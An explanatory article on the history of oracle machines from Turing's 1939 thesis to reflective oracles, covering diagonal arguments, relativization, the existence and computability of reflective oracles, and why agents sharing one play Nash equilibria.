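# From Turing's oracle machines to reflective oracles

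## What is an oracle machine, and why can it not predict machines of its own kind?

An oracle machine is a mathematical model of a computer that can consult an outside source, the oracle, whose answers can include ones that no computer program could work out. The British mathematician Alan Turing introduced the idea in his Princeton doctoral thesis, *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1938), which the London Mathematical Society published the following year. It became a basic tool of computability theory, the study of what programs can and cannot do in principle. Turing also proved that his oracle machines cannot solve a certain problem about themselves. The same difficulty arises in game theory, where a rational player has to predict other players who are also predicting it. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) described an oracle that avoids the difficulty by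 answering some questions at random, and later work used it to study agents that are part of the world they reason about.

### The halting problem

A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer program with unlimited time and memory. It has an endless tape of squares, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, a finite set of internal states, and a finite table of rules. Based on the current state and the symbol under the head, the table determines what the machine writes, which way the head moves, and which state comes next. Since the table is finite, a single number can encode it, and another machine can take that number as input. A "universal" machine can run any other machine given its number.

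The halting problem is the task of deciding, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Running the program is not enough, because a program that is still going after a billion steps may stop at the next one. No Turing machine can solve the halting problem. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, give the usual proof, which goes like this.

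Suppose that some program H always gets it right: H(p, x) returns "yes" if program p halts on input x, and "no" if it does not. Then anyone can write a program q that uses H as a subroutine. Given a program p as input, q does the following:

1. It runs H(p, p), which tells it whether p halts when the input is p's own text.
2. If the answer is "yes", q enters an endless loop.
3. If the answer is "no", q halts at once.

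Suppose q runs on its own text. If q halts, then H(q, q) returned "yes", and step 2 put q into a loop, so q does not halt. If q does not halt, then H(q, q) returned "no", and step 3 made q halt. Both cases are contradictory, so H cannot exist.

This is a diagonal argument, which proves that a predictor cannot exist by showing that some machine could consult it and do the opposite of what it predicts. The name comes from Georg Cantor's proof that no list contains every infinite sequence of 0s and 1s. If the sequences are written one under another, flipping the digits along the diagonal gives a new sequence that differs from the nth row at the nth place. The halting proof assumes only that H is always right and that q can call it, so the same proof also works for much stronger machines.

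Hamkins and Nenu point out that neither the halting problem nor this proof appears in Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers, which textbooks usually credit with the result. Stephen Kleene published the argument in 1952, and Martin Davis named the problem in 1958. Turing's machines were supposed to run forever, printing 0s and 1s. He called a machine "circle-free" if it prints infinitely many of these digits, and he proved that no machine can determine which machines are circle-free. From that he showed that no machine can determine whether a given program will ever print a given symbol, which is essentially the halting problem. The circle-free problem is the one relevant to the oracle.

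### Turing's oracle

Turing's long paper is mainly about Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, and the oracle takes up about a page and a half of it, as Philip Welch remarks in *Truth and Turing*. Gödel had proved that every system of logic of a suitable kind leaves some truths unproved. His method also provides a way to turn a system L into a more complete system L′. One can then extend L′ in the same way, and after infinitely many rounds combine all the results and extend them again. Turing labelled the stages with ordinals, numbers that continue past infinity, and asked whether every problem of a certain type is solved at some stage.

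Turing used the term "number-theoretic" for problems of determining whether some simple computable function takes the value 0 for infinitely many whole numbers. His 1939 paper shows that the Riemann hypothesis, which is still unsolved, can be stated in this form. It also shows that every number-theoretic statement is equivalent to saying that some particular machine is circle-free.

Section 4 of the paper proves that some problems are not number-theoretic. Turing supposes that he has an unspecified means of solving number-theoretic problems, "a kind of oracle as it were", and says nothing more about it except that it cannot be a machine. He calls a machine that uses the oracle an o-machine. It is an ordinary machine with a special state o for which the table of rules has no entry. When the machine enters o, a marked stretch of its tape holds a formula that encodes a number-theoretic statement.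 The oracle determines whether the statement is true, and the machine moves to state p if it is true or state t if it is false. The machine then follows its table until it next enters o.

Turing proves by contradiction that no o-machine can decide which o-machines are circle-free, meaning that they print infinitely many digits. If one could, an o-machine could go through the description numbers of all o-machines in order and list the circle-free ones. Let φₙ(m) be the mth digit printed by the nth machine on this list. Another o-machine could then print 1 − φₙ(n) as its nth digit. It could always compute this digit, because the nth machine on the list is circle-free and eventually prints its nth digit. The new machine would therefore be circle-free too and appear on the list, say in Kth place. Then φ_K(n) = 1 − φₙ(n) for every n. When n = K, this gives φ_K(K) = 1 − φ_K(K), which is false whether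 φ_K(K) is 0 or 1.

Turing reused this argument from his 1936 paper almost unchanged, except that every machine in it, including the tester and the machine that contradicts the tester, now has the oracle. In *Turing Reducibility*, Soare (2016) traces one of the most important ideas of modern computability theory to half a page of this section.

### Relativization

Mathematicians now allow an oracle for any set of numbers. An oracle for a set B answers questions of the form "does n belong to B?". A set A is *computable relative to B* if some oracle machine with an oracle for B decides for every number whether it belongs to A, asking finitely many questions each time. Relativization means repeating a definition or proof about Turing machines for machines that all have the same oracle.

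A machine with an oracle for the halting problem can determine with one query whether a program e will ever print at least n digits. It writes a second program that runs e and halts when the nth digit appears, then queries the oracle to find out whether this second program halts. The circle-free problem, which is to decide whether e will print *infinitely* many digits, is harder, because checking n = 1, 2, 3 and so on never ends if the answer is yes. Hamkins and Nenu show that no other method using a halting oracle can always decide it either, because the problem is exactly as hard as the halting problem for machines that already have a halting oracle. Turing's oracle, which could settle circle-freeness for ordinary machines, was therefore one step stronger than a halting oracle.

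The halting proof relativizes, which means it still works when every machine has the oracle for B. Suppose that H, using this oracle, decides which of these machines halt. The program q calls H on itself and does the opposite of what H predicts. Since q also has the oracle for B, H must decide correctly whether q halts, which leads to the same contradiction as before. A halting oracle therefore settles the halting problem for ordinary machines, but not for machines that use that oracle. A second, stronger oracle can settle the problem for those machines, but the machines that use the second oracle have a still harder halting problem, and so on without end.

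Emil Post developed relative computability after Turing (Soare 2008, *The Interplay Between Computability and Incomputability*), and his work led to a hierarchy in which each level corresponds to a form of statement. "This program halts" means that *there is* a step at which it stops. "This program is circle-free" means that *for every* n *there is* a step by which it has printed n digits. Deciding the first requires one halting oracle, deciding the second requires two, and each further alternation of "for every" and "there is" in general requires one more. An oracle machine can predict the machines below it in this hierarchy but has no general way to predict those on its own level.

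Another main use of oracles is to show that a method of proof cannot work. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some polynomial in the length of the input; NP is the class for which a program can check a proposed solution that quickly. Maier (2026), in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*, reported that whether the two are equal was still an open question in late November 2026. Baker, Gill and Solovay (1975), in *Relativizations of the P =? NP Question*, constructed one oracle relative to which P equals NP and another relative to which they differ. The problem that separates the classes for the second oracle, B, is whether B contains any string of n bits. Checking a proposed string takes a single question, but a program that runs for fewer than 2ⁿ steps cannot ask about all 2ⁿ strings. The paper's construction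 takes the fast programs one at a time, runs each at a length where it cannot ask about every string, and then fills in B to make its answer wrong. A proof that P and NP are equal, or that they differ, must fail if it would work unchanged with any oracle attached, because it would contradict one of the two constructions. Ordinary diagonal arguments are therefore unlikely to separate P from NP, and general step-by-step simulation is unlikely to prove them equal. Other kinds of proof remain possible. Fortnow, in *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory*, discusses IP = PSPACE, a theorem about interactive proofs that is true even though it fails relative to some oracles.

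### Two programs play Matching Pennies

Classical decision theory and game theory assume an ideal reasoner who may not know which possible world is real, but who can work out exactly what each available action would lead to in any given world. This is an accepted idealization, since real agents have limited time and memory. Fallenstein and colleagues argue that it has problems even for agents with unlimited computing power, and they show this with a very small game.

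In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins it if they differ. Suppose both players are Turing machines, and each has the other's full source code. Kleene's second recursion theorem guarantees that one can write such a pair of programs. Each machine then has all the information that determines what the other will do.

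Suppose two programs play a game, and each tries to predict the other's move by running the other's code. The first program simulates the second, which simulates the first, and so on without end, so neither program ever chooses a move.

Suppose a better method of prediction could avoid the loop, so that each player predicts the other correctly and then picks the winning reply. Both programs are deterministic, so the game must end in one of four ways.

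| First player | Second player | Winner | Player who should have chosen differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| heads | heads | first | second, who wins with tails |
| heads | tails | second | first, who wins with tails |
| tails | tails | first | second, who wins with heads |
| tails | heads | second | first, who wins with heads |

In every row, the loser had a correct prediction and a winning reply but did not play that reply, so no row is possible. A program that always plays heads is easy to predict, but a contradiction arises when both players predict and both act on their predictions. This is the diagonal argument again, with the second player in the role of q, doing the opposite of what the first expects.

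A halting oracle does not help. A player with one could predict any ordinary Turing machine that is sure to make a choice, by asking whether a program that runs the opponent and halts only on "heads" ever halts. But the opponent also has the halting oracle, which makes it an oracle machine, and a halting oracle cannot answer such questions about oracle machines in general. A stronger oracle from further up the hierarchy would let the first player predict the second, but the second could not predict the first, so the game would no longer be between equals. No other deterministic oracle would serve both players either, because the table of four outcomes holds however the players arrive at their predictions.

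The economist Ken Binmore described the problem in 1987, in a passage that Fallenstein and colleagues quote. He wrote that a universal Turing machine cannot "predict its opponents' behavior perfectly and simultaneously participate in the action", and he considered perfect rationality an unattainable ideal in this sense.

Game theory avoids this problem by letting players randomize. A *mixed strategy* is a probability distribution over a player's actions. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can raise their expected payoff by changing only their own strategy. Equivalently, each player gives positive probability only to actions that have the highest expected payoff against the others' strategies.

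In Matching Pennies, suppose the second player chooses heads with probability q. The first player then expects to win q dollars by playing heads and 1 − q by playing tails. If q is above ½, the first player should always play heads, but then the second should always play tails, which contradicts the assumption by making q equal to 0. If q is below ½, the first should always play tails and the second should always play heads, which makes q equal to 1, again a contradiction. So q must be ½, and the same reasoning fixes the first player's probability at ½. At this unique equilibrium, each player can have a perfectly accurate forecast of the other ("heads with probability ½") and still have no reason to play differently. A forecast of simply "heads" or "tails" would become wrong once both players acted on their forecasts.

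Game theory, however, treats the players as special objects. The description of a game must include a complete list of players, and the theory then assigns each of them a distribution without specifying the process inside the player that produces it. In the real world, as Fallenstein and colleagues put it, players are physical things no different in kind from rocks or clouds, and no list identifies them. An agent that models its surroundings as one large program, with its opponent somewhere inside, still has to predict a machine of its own kind. Fallenstein and colleagues propose letting all the machines share a single oracle and dropping the requirement that its answers be deterministic.

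## How can an oracle answer questions about machines that consult it?

Reflective oracles grew out of a problem in logic. Alfred Tarski proved that a rich enough formal language cannot define which of its own sentences are true, because it could then express "this sentence is false". *Topological truth predicates* (Benya_Fallenstein, 2014), a post on the AI Alignment Forum, proposed a function that comes close to defining truth. Given two sentences that cannot both be true, it returns 0 if the first is true, 1 if the second is true, and any number from 0 to 1 if neither is. The sentences may mention the function itself, provided that a sufficiently small change in its values never makes a true sentence false.

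The post relied on advanced set theory, and Paul Christiano commented that few people could follow it. He described a similar idea using oracle machines, which he had discussed with the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson in March 2013 and worked out with Jessica Taylor that April. His oracle took a machine and a number n, and returned a fraction within 1/n of the probability that the machine outputs 1. Fallenstein simplified the oracle so that it gave yes-or-no answers, and published the result with Christiano and Taylor in 2015.

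### The definition

A *probabilistic oracle machine* is a Turing machine that can flip coins and can consult an oracle whose answers may also be random. A *query* is a pair (M, p), where M is such a machine and p is a rational number from 0 to 1. It stands for the question "is the probability that M outputs 1 above p?", and the oracle O answers 1 for yes or 0 for no. To begin with, suppose that M is certain to halt and output either 0 or 1. Fallenstein and colleagues call O *reflective* if it meets two conditions for every such query:

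- If M outputs 1 with probability above p when it runs with O, then O always answers 1.
- If M outputs 1 with probability below p when it runs with O, then O always answers 0.

If the probability is exactly p, neither condition applies, and O may answer 0 or 1, or choose between them at random with any odds. The definition is circular because M may query O, even about M itself, so O's answers affect the probabilities they must describe.

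Calls to the oracle O are independent random events, even when they repeat the same query, so O is completely described by its probabilities of answering 1 to each possible query. If O always repeated its first random answer, a player in a game like Matching Pennies who used a query to choose heads or tails would lose to an opponent who made the same query and chose the opposite side. With independent calls, the opponent can learn the probability of each choice but not which one the player made.

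### Liar machines

Let L be a machine built for the diagonal argument. It queries the oracle on (L, ½), that is, on whether L itself outputs 1 with probability above ½. L then outputs 0 if the answer is 1, and 1 if the answer is 0.

Let x be the probability that the oracle answers 1, so that L outputs 1 with probability 1 − x.

- If x is below ½, then 1 − x is above ½, and the first condition requires x = 1, a contradiction.
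- If x is above ½, then 1 − x is below ½, and the second condition requires x = 0, again a contradiction.
- If x = ½, then L outputs 1 with probability exactly ½, so neither condition applies.

Every reflective oracle must therefore answer this query with a fair coin flip. If the threshold is ⅓ instead, the same reasoning rules out any x below ⅔, which would require x = 1, and any x above ⅔, which would require x = 0. The oracle has to answer 1 with probability ⅔, and the machine then outputs 1 with probability ⅓. Because the machine outputs the opposite of the oracle's answer, its probability of outputting 1 must equal whatever threshold it uses, and at that threshold the oracle is free to randomize.

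More complicated machines designed to contradict the oracle also fail. Suppose a machine makes the query with threshold ½ twice and outputs 1 only if both answers are 0. If the oracle answers 1 with probability x, and the calls are independent, the machine outputs 1 with probability (1 − x)². This has to equal ½, so x is 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.29.

For other machines, the oracle has more than one consistent way to answer. If a machine M queries the oracle about (M, ½) and *repeats* the answer, the probability that M outputs 1 can be 0, ½ or 1. There are therefore many reflective oracles.

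### Why a reflective oracle exists

These examples involve one machine at a time. A reflective oracle has to satisfy its conditions for infinitely many machines at once, and each machine may query the oracle about any of the others. The existence proof by Fallenstein and colleagues describes a candidate oracle by two infinite tables, an idea from Benya_Fallenstein (2015), in *Multibit reflective oracles*:

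- query(M, p) is the probability that the oracle answers 1 to the query (M, p).
- eval(M) is an estimate of the probability that M outputs 1.

At first the entries can be any numbers from 0 to 1, and they don't have to agree with each other. The proof then defines a rule for correcting the tables and shows that some pair of tables needs no correction.

The corrected entry for query(M, p) must be 1 if eval(M) is above p and 0 if eval(M) is below p. If eval(M) equals p, the entry may be any number from 0 to 1. To correct eval(M), the proof uses only the first step of M's computation. A machine partway through its run, together with whatever is on its tape, counts as another machine, so one step turns M into a machine that already has an entry.

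| First step of M | Corrected value of eval(M) |
|---|---|
| an ordinary step that leads to N | eval(N) |
| a coin flip that leads to N with probability r and otherwise to N′ | r · eval(N) + (1 − r) · eval(N′) |
| a query (M′, p) that leads to N₁ if the answer is 1 and to N₀ if it is 0 | q · eval(N₁) + (1 − q) · eval(N₀), where q = query(M′, p) |
| halting with output 1 | 1 |
| halting with output 0 | 0 |

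Because some entries are free, the rule gives each pair of tables a *set* of permitted corrections. A fixed point is a pair of tables that belongs to its own set. Induction on T shows that, at a fixed point, eval(M) is at least the probability that M outputs 1 within T steps and at most the probability that M does not output 0 within T steps. If M is certain to halt, both bounds converge as T grows to the probability that M outputs 1, so eval(M) equals that probability. The query table then gives correct answers about machines that use it, so it describes a reflective oracle.

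It remains to show that a fixed point exists. Shizuo Kakutani proved a fixed-point theorem for set-valued maps of this kind, and game theorists use it to prove that Nash equilibria exist. Ky Fan extended the theorem to infinitely many dimensions in 1952. Applying Fan's version requires the following facts.

**The space is convex and compact.** A pair of tables is a point in a cube with infinitely many coordinates, each from 0 to 1. The cube is convex, meaning any weighted average of two points in it is also in it. It is also compact, which roughly means that any sequence of points in it has a subsequence that converges to a point in it.

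**Each set of corrections is non-empty, closed and convex.** Every entry is either a single required number or the whole interval from 0 to 1. The proof needs a randomized oracle here because a deterministic one could answer only 0 or 1 at the threshold, and that set isn't convex, since it lacks their average, ½.

**The map has a closed graph.** This means that if a sequence of table pairs converges entry by entry, and the permitted corrections chosen for them do too, then the limit of the corrections is a permitted correction of the limit of the pairs. The rules for eval use only sums and products, so they still hold in the limit. For query, if the limit of eval(M) is above p, then eval(M) is above p from some point in the sequence onwards. The corrected answers are all 1 from that point, so their limit is 1. The same argument works when the limit of eval(M) is below p, and when it equals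 p, every answer is allowed.

The machine L shows why the oracle needs to randomize. As x rises from 0 to 1, the required answer is 1 until x reaches ½ and 0 afterwards. A deterministic rule would jump from 1 to 0 at x = ½, so its answer would never equal x. If every answer from 0 to 1 is allowed at x = ½, the answer can be ½, which equals x.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) adds the missing detail that sequences are enough to check that a graph is closed only if the space has a suitable notion of distance. This space has one because it has countably many coordinates.

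### Machines that may never halt

Early versions of the oracle gave useful answers only about machines that were certain to halt. The proof also covers other machines if the second condition instead requires O to answer 0 when M outputs 0 with probability above 1 − p. For machines that always halt with 0 or 1, the two versions of the condition are equivalent.

Suppose M outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.2, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must answer 1 for every p below 0.3 and 0 for every p above 0.8. For p between 0.3 and 0.8, neither condition applies. The fixed point gives eval(M) some value from 0.3 to 0.8, and the oracle answers 1 for p below that value and 0 for p above it. If the value is 0.55, the oracle treats M as a machine that outputs 1 with probability 0.55 and 0 with probability 0.45, splitting the probability of running forever equally between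 the two outputs. This assignment of probabilities is the oracle's *completion* of M.

A machine can recover the value 0.55 by binary search. It queries ½ and gets 1, so the value is at least ½. It queries ¾ and gets 0, then ⅝ and gets 0, and so on. Each query halves the interval that contains the value. If a threshold equals the value, the answer may be random, but the value is an endpoint of both halves, so the search still converges to it. The search never runs M, so it works even if M doesn't halt.

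*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) uses a looser definition that lets the oracle randomize for every threshold from 0.3 to 0.8. The search can then end at different values on different runs, and the completion is their average. Wyeth and colleagues return to a single cutoff, which extends more easily to machines with more than two possible outputs. Each output then gets its own cutoff, and the cutoffs must add up to 1.

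Binary search can also convert any oracle machine M into one that is certain to halt. The new machine starts with the interval from 0 to 1. In each round it queries the oracle about M at the midpoint and flips a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, it outputs the oracle's answer and halts. Otherwise, it continues with the half of the interval that the answer indicates. It halts in each round with probability ½, so it is certain to halt eventually. In the example, it outputs 1 with probability 0.55. In general, it outputs 0 and 1 each with at least the probability that M does, so if M was already certain to output 0 or 1, the probabilities don't change. This result is called the totalizing lemma.

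No ordinary program can convert every program into one that always halts while preserving any 0 or 1 that the original would output. If one could, someone could write a program that converts itself, runs the result and outputs the opposite. That program would always halt, so its converted version would have to give the same output, but the program was written to output the opposite of its converted version.

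If we list all oracle machines and use the lemma to convert each one, we can define f(i, n) as the probability that the ith converted machine outputs 1 on input n. A single machine with a reflective oracle can output 1 with probability f(i, n) for any i and n, whereas no circle-free machine could compute the digits of all of Turing's circle-free machines. The list includes every function from whole numbers to probabilities that machines with this oracle can produce while being certain to halt. One such function is d(n) = 1 − f(n, n), which a machine can produce by running the nth converted machine on n and flipping its output. If d is in Kth place on the list, then f(K, K) = 1 − f(K, K). This equation has no solution if f(K, K) must be 0 or 1, as Turing's digits were, but a probability can satisfy it, with f(K, K) = ½.

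Mathematicians call this the converse Lawvere property. In 1969 William Lawvere proved a general form of the diagonal argument. If a list indexed by some set contains every function from that set to a set of values, then every transformation of the values leaves at least one of them fixed. Swapping 0 and 1 changes both, so no such list exists when the values are 0 and 1. Every continuous transformation of the interval from 0 to 1 leaves some point fixed, so the argument gives no contradiction there. The reflective oracle provides a list for that interval, at least for functions that its machines can produce.

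### How powerful is a reflective oracle?

The fixed-point proof gives no method of finding the oracle. Leike and colleagues prove that at least one reflective oracle is *limit-computable*, meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses at each of the oracle's probabilities that converges to the right value. No program can determine when a guess is close.

Their program lists all queries and searches a tree of partial oracles. A partial oracle at level k gives probabilities for only the first k queries, rounded to multiples of 2⁻ᵏ, so each level has finitely many partial oracles. The search moves from a partial oracle at level k to one at level k + 1 that changes the existing probabilities by at most 2⁻ᵏ⁻¹.

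At each level, the program tests whether the partial oracle is consistent. It runs the machines in the first k queries for up to k steps, using the partial oracle's probabilities minus a small margin for rounding, and abandons any run that needs more steps or makes a query further down the list. These runs give lower bounds on each machine's true probabilities of outputting 1 and 0. The test fails if a lower bound shows that the oracle must answer 1 or 0 to one of the queries and the partial oracle does not give that answer. If no extension passes, the program goes back a level and tries another branch.

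A reflective oracle exists, and rounding it off at each level gives an infinite path that passes every test, so the search cannot run out of branches. Since each level is finite, the program returns to it only finitely many times. The partial oracles therefore stop changing at one level after another, and their limit is reflective. Wyeth and colleagues repeat the construction with a wider margin of 2⁻ᵏ so that the lower bounds never fall from one level to the next.

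But no reflective oracle is computable. Suppose a program could compute, to within ⅓, the probability that O answers 1 to any given query. Let T be a machine that computes this number for the query (T, ½), then outputs 0 if the result is above ½ and 1 otherwise. T is deterministic and always halts, so it outputs 1 with probability 0 or 1, and O must always give the same answer to this query. If O always answers 1, the computed number is at least ⅔, so T outputs 0 and O should have answered 0. If O always answers 0, the number is at most ⅓, so T outputs 1 and O should have answered 1.

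This argument works only if T can *compute* the oracle's probability. A machine that can only query the oracle gets random bits. It could make the query 1,001 times and do the opposite of the majority, but if the oracle answers each query by flipping a fair coin, the majority is equally likely to be either answer, so there is no contradiction.

Leike and colleagues extend the argument to show that reflective oracles are not halting oracles. Suppose that a machine H could solve the halting problem with the help of any reflective oracle, outputting 1 with probability above ½ for programs that halt and below ½ for programs that do not. Let O be the limit-computable reflective oracle. A query about H with threshold ½ is never exactly at the threshold, so O's answer is definite and settles whether a given program halts. A machine could then compute O's own probabilities:

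1. It takes a guess from the program that approximates O.
2. It writes a second program that halts if it finds a later guess more than ⅓ away from this one.
3. It uses O to determine whether the second program halts. If so, it moves on to the next guess and repeats. If not, the current guess is within ⅓ of the true value.

Since the guesses converge, the process ends. All the answers are definite, so the machine is deterministic, and T can use it to produce the same contradiction as before.

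A halting oracle can compute O by these same steps, but O cannot solve the halting problem, so O is strictly weaker. O can make predictions about machines that consult it because it gives less information than a halting oracle. When a machine runs forever, O still assigns probabilities to its output but doesn't reveal that the machine never halts. Benya_Fallenstein notes that the halting problem rules out an oracle that reveals this about machines that consult it.

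Some reflective oracles are much stronger. The oracle may assign any probabilities to a machine that never halts, and Wyeth and colleagues show that one can choose these freely and still complete the rest of the oracle. The choices could, for example, encode the solution to the halting problem. Because the choices are free, some reflective oracles are not limit-computable.

### Oracles with a resource limit

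The forum post *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* describes a version that a program can compute, because it requires correct answers only about machines that finish quickly. Setting a time limit for each machine does not work. Let B(n) be a machine that simulates some long computation for n steps. If the computation has finished, B(n) outputs the result, and otherwise it queries the oracle about B(2ⁿ) and outputs the answer. Since 2ⁿ has only about n binary digits, each B(n) runs quickly relative to n, and the oracle has to be right about all of these machines. A chain of queries then reveals the result of any computation that finishes, however long it takes.

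The post solves this by setting one limit for the whole chain. The starting machine has a bound on its running time and the length of its queries, and every later machine in the chain must stay within the same bound. Only finitely many queries are short enough, so finding consistent answers becomes a finite problem. The oracle remains fairly powerful. For instance, a machine can find out whether a puzzle has a solution by asking about another machine that guesses at random and checks its guess, with a threshold smaller than the probability of any single guess.

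The tradeoff is that the oracle can give any answer about machines that exceed the bound, or that query it about machines that do. The post is also preliminary, and its author worked out the theorems in about two hours. One commenter found the proof of the first theorem unclear and the existence proof not rigorous, but expected that the existence proof could be made to work.

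## Why do agents that share a reflective oracle play Nash equilibria?

Two programs that try to predict each other by simulation never finish. An agent with a reflective oracle can avoid simulation by asking the oracle which of its own actions is better. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that if several such agents share a world and an oracle, their choices form a Nash equilibrium.

### An agent that makes one query

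Causal decision theory is the rule that an agent should choose the action whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. A robot following this rule imagines replacing the output of its decision-making component with each possible action in turn, keeping the rest of the world the same, and compares the results.

Fallenstein and colleagues represent the world as a probabilistic oracle machine W, the *world program*, which simulates everything that happens and returns the outcome. If the agent is unsure which world it lives in, W picks one of the agent's hypotheses at random, using the probabilities the agent assigns to them, then simulates it. The agent's decision procedure A is a subroutine of W. In the paper's example, W returns $20 if A outputs 0 and $15 if A outputs 1.

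A second machine, the *counterfactual world program* W_A(a), works like W but uses the action a in place of A's output. Here W_A(0) returns $20 and W_A(1) returns $15. A function u gives each outcome a utility from 0 to 1. U(0) and U(1) are the expected utilities of the two actions.

The agent cannot estimate the expected utility of each action by running W_A many times and averaging, because the world may contain another agent that simulates the first, and the simulations could then loop endlessly. Using the oracle to estimate these values by binary search would avoid the loop, but Wyeth and colleagues point out that this method does not handle ties. If two actions are exactly equally good, an agent that refines its estimates until one action comes out ahead will never choose.

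The solution is a machine E that runs W_A(1) and W_A(0) once each, computes the utilities u(1) and u(0) of the two outcomes, and outputs 1 with probability (u(1) − u(0) + 1)/2. The utilities differ by at most 1, so this formula always gives a valid probability. Averaged over the randomness in both runs, E outputs 1 with probability (U(1) − U(0) + 1)/2, which is above ½ exactly when action 1 is better. The agent A queries the oracle on (E, ½) and uses the answer as its action.

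Theorem 3.1 in the paper states that A always chooses a best action if and only if the oracle answers this query reflectively. The proof compares what the two conditions require:

- If U(1) is above U(0), choosing a best action means always choosing 1. E outputs 1 with probability above ½, so a reflective oracle must always answer 1.
- If U(1) is below U(0), choosing a best action means always choosing 0. E outputs 1 with probability below ½, so a reflective oracle must always answer 0.
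- If they are equal, either action is best, and the oracle may answer in any way.

In the example, suppose utility is dollars divided by 100. E then outputs 1 with probability (0.15 − 0.20 + 1)/2 = 0.475, so the oracle must answer 0 and the agent gets the $20. An agent with more than two actions can compare the first two, compare the winner with the third, and so on.

### Several agents in one world

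Now suppose that the world program contains n such agents and that a machine F turns their actions into the outcome F(A₁, …, Aₙ). Agent i has its own utility function and a counterfactual world program, which replaces Aᵢ with a chosen action and runs the other agents as usual. This gives the agent a machine Eᵢ, and it acts on the oracle's answer to (Eᵢ, ½).

The code is circular, since E₁ runs A₂, which queries the oracle about E₂, which runs A₁. Kleene's recursion theorem allows this. The programs don't loop, because A₂ passes the description of E₂ to the oracle without running E₂. Every agent makes one query and halts.

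Let sᵢ be the probability that agent i chooses action 1, which is also the probability that the oracle answers 1 to (Eᵢ, ½). By Theorem 4.1, the strategies s₁, …, sₙ form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle answers all n queries reflectively.

If the oracle's answers are reflective, the strategies form a Nash equilibrium. Calls to the oracle are independent, so each agent faces opponents who randomize independently with probabilities sⱼ, as in an ordinary game. By Theorem 3.1, each agent gives positive probability only to actions that are best against those opponents, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium. Conversely, if the strategies form a Nash equilibrium, every agent chooses only best actions, so by Theorem 3.1 the oracle's answer to each (Eᵢ, ½) is reflective.

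The agents can also play any equilibrium of any finite game with two actions per player and rational payoffs. For a given equilibrium, one can fix the oracle's probability of answering 1 to (Eᵢ, ½) at sᵢ for each player i. The fixed-point proof that reflective oracles exist still works with some probabilities held constant, so one can fill in the answers to all other queries reflectively. Theorem 4.1 ensures that the fixed answers are reflective too.

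jessicata (2015), in *Forum Digest*, called this a one-to-one correspondence between reflective oracles and Nash equilibria. Benya_Fallenstein had described it more accurately as many-to-one, because an oracle also contains information about many things besides the game. Two oracles can agree about the players and differ about everything else.

Wyeth and colleagues extend the result to games with many moves, where each player makes the same kind of comparison at every move. The resulting strategies are best replies to each other even after sequences of moves that the players would never make.

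### Two worked games

In Matching Pennies, let action 1 be heads, and let winning have utility 1 and losing 0. The first player wins if the coins match. The first player plays heads with probability p, and the second plays heads with probability q.

The first player's expected utility is q for heads and 1 − q for tails, so its machine E₁ outputs 1 with probability (q − (1 − q) + 1)/2 = q. The second player's expected utility is 1 − p for heads and p for tails, so E₂ outputs 1 with probability 1 − p. By Theorem 4.1, p and q must form a Nash equilibrium, and this game's only equilibrium is p = q = ½. Every reflective oracle therefore makes both players choose heads with probability ½. The oracle can randomize in this case because each machine outputs 1 with probability exactly ½, which is the threshold.

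Neither player's program contains a coin flip, so all the randomness comes from the oracle. Fallenstein and colleagues compare this with *self-ratification*, a condition discussed by the philosophers James Joyce and Allan Gibbard. An action is self-ratifying if it is still the best one after the agent treats its own choice as evidence about the world. Unlike a coin flip, choosing heads is not self-ratifying against an opponent who predicts accurately, because it is evidence that the opponent will play tails, and the first player would then rather have chosen tails.

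Other games constrain the oracle less. Suppose two players each get 1 if both choose action 1, ½ if both choose action 0, and 0 if they choose differently. If the other player chooses 1 with probability q, action 1 has expected payoff q and action 0 has expected payoff (1 − q)/2. E then outputs 1 with probability (3q + 1)/4, which is above ½ when q is above ⅓. There are three consistent possibilities.

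| Each player's probability of choosing 1 | Probability that E outputs 1 | Oracle's answer | Expected payoff to each player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | must be 1 | 1 |
| 0 | ¼ | must be 0 | ½ |
| ⅓ | ½ | may be random | ⅓ |

No other combination works. If q is above ⅓, the first player must always choose 1, and the second must then do the same. If q is below ⅓, both must always choose 0. If q is exactly ⅓, the second player is randomizing, which is possible only if the first player's probability is also ⅓.

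### Turning queries into a game

Theorem 5.1 goes in the opposite direction, from queries to a game. Given a suitable set of queries, Fallenstein and colleagues construct a game whose Nash equilibria provide reflective answers to them. The set must meet three conditions:

- It is *finite*.
- It is *closed*, meaning that the machines in it only ever make queries that are also in the set, whatever the oracle answers.
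- It is *bounded*, meaning that there is a number B such that no machine in it makes more than B queries in a run, whatever the oracle answers.

These conditions exclude the machines of the totalizing lemma, which may continue their binary search for any number of rounds.

For each query (M, p), the game has a *main player* whose action represents the oracle's answer. Action 0 always has a payoff of p. Action 1 has an expected payoff equal to the probability that M outputs 1. The main player therefore has to choose 1 if this probability is above p and 0 if it is below p, as a reflective oracle does.

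M may make the same query several times and get independent answers, so one player's single action cannot represent them all. Each main player therefore has B *copy players* to provide the separate answers. An *auxiliary player* for each copy ensures that the copy chooses 1 with the same probability as the main player. The copy gets a payoff of 1 if its action matches the auxiliary player's. The auxiliary player gets a payoff of 1 if its action matches the main player's and the copy's does not.

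Suppose the main player chooses 1 with probability x and the copy does so with probability c. The auxiliary player expects (1 − x)c from action 0 and x(1 − c) from action 1. If c is above x, action 0 is better, so the auxiliary player always chooses it. The copy must then always choose 0 too, which contradicts c being above x. If c is below x, both always choose 1, which is also a contradiction. So c equals x at every equilibrium.

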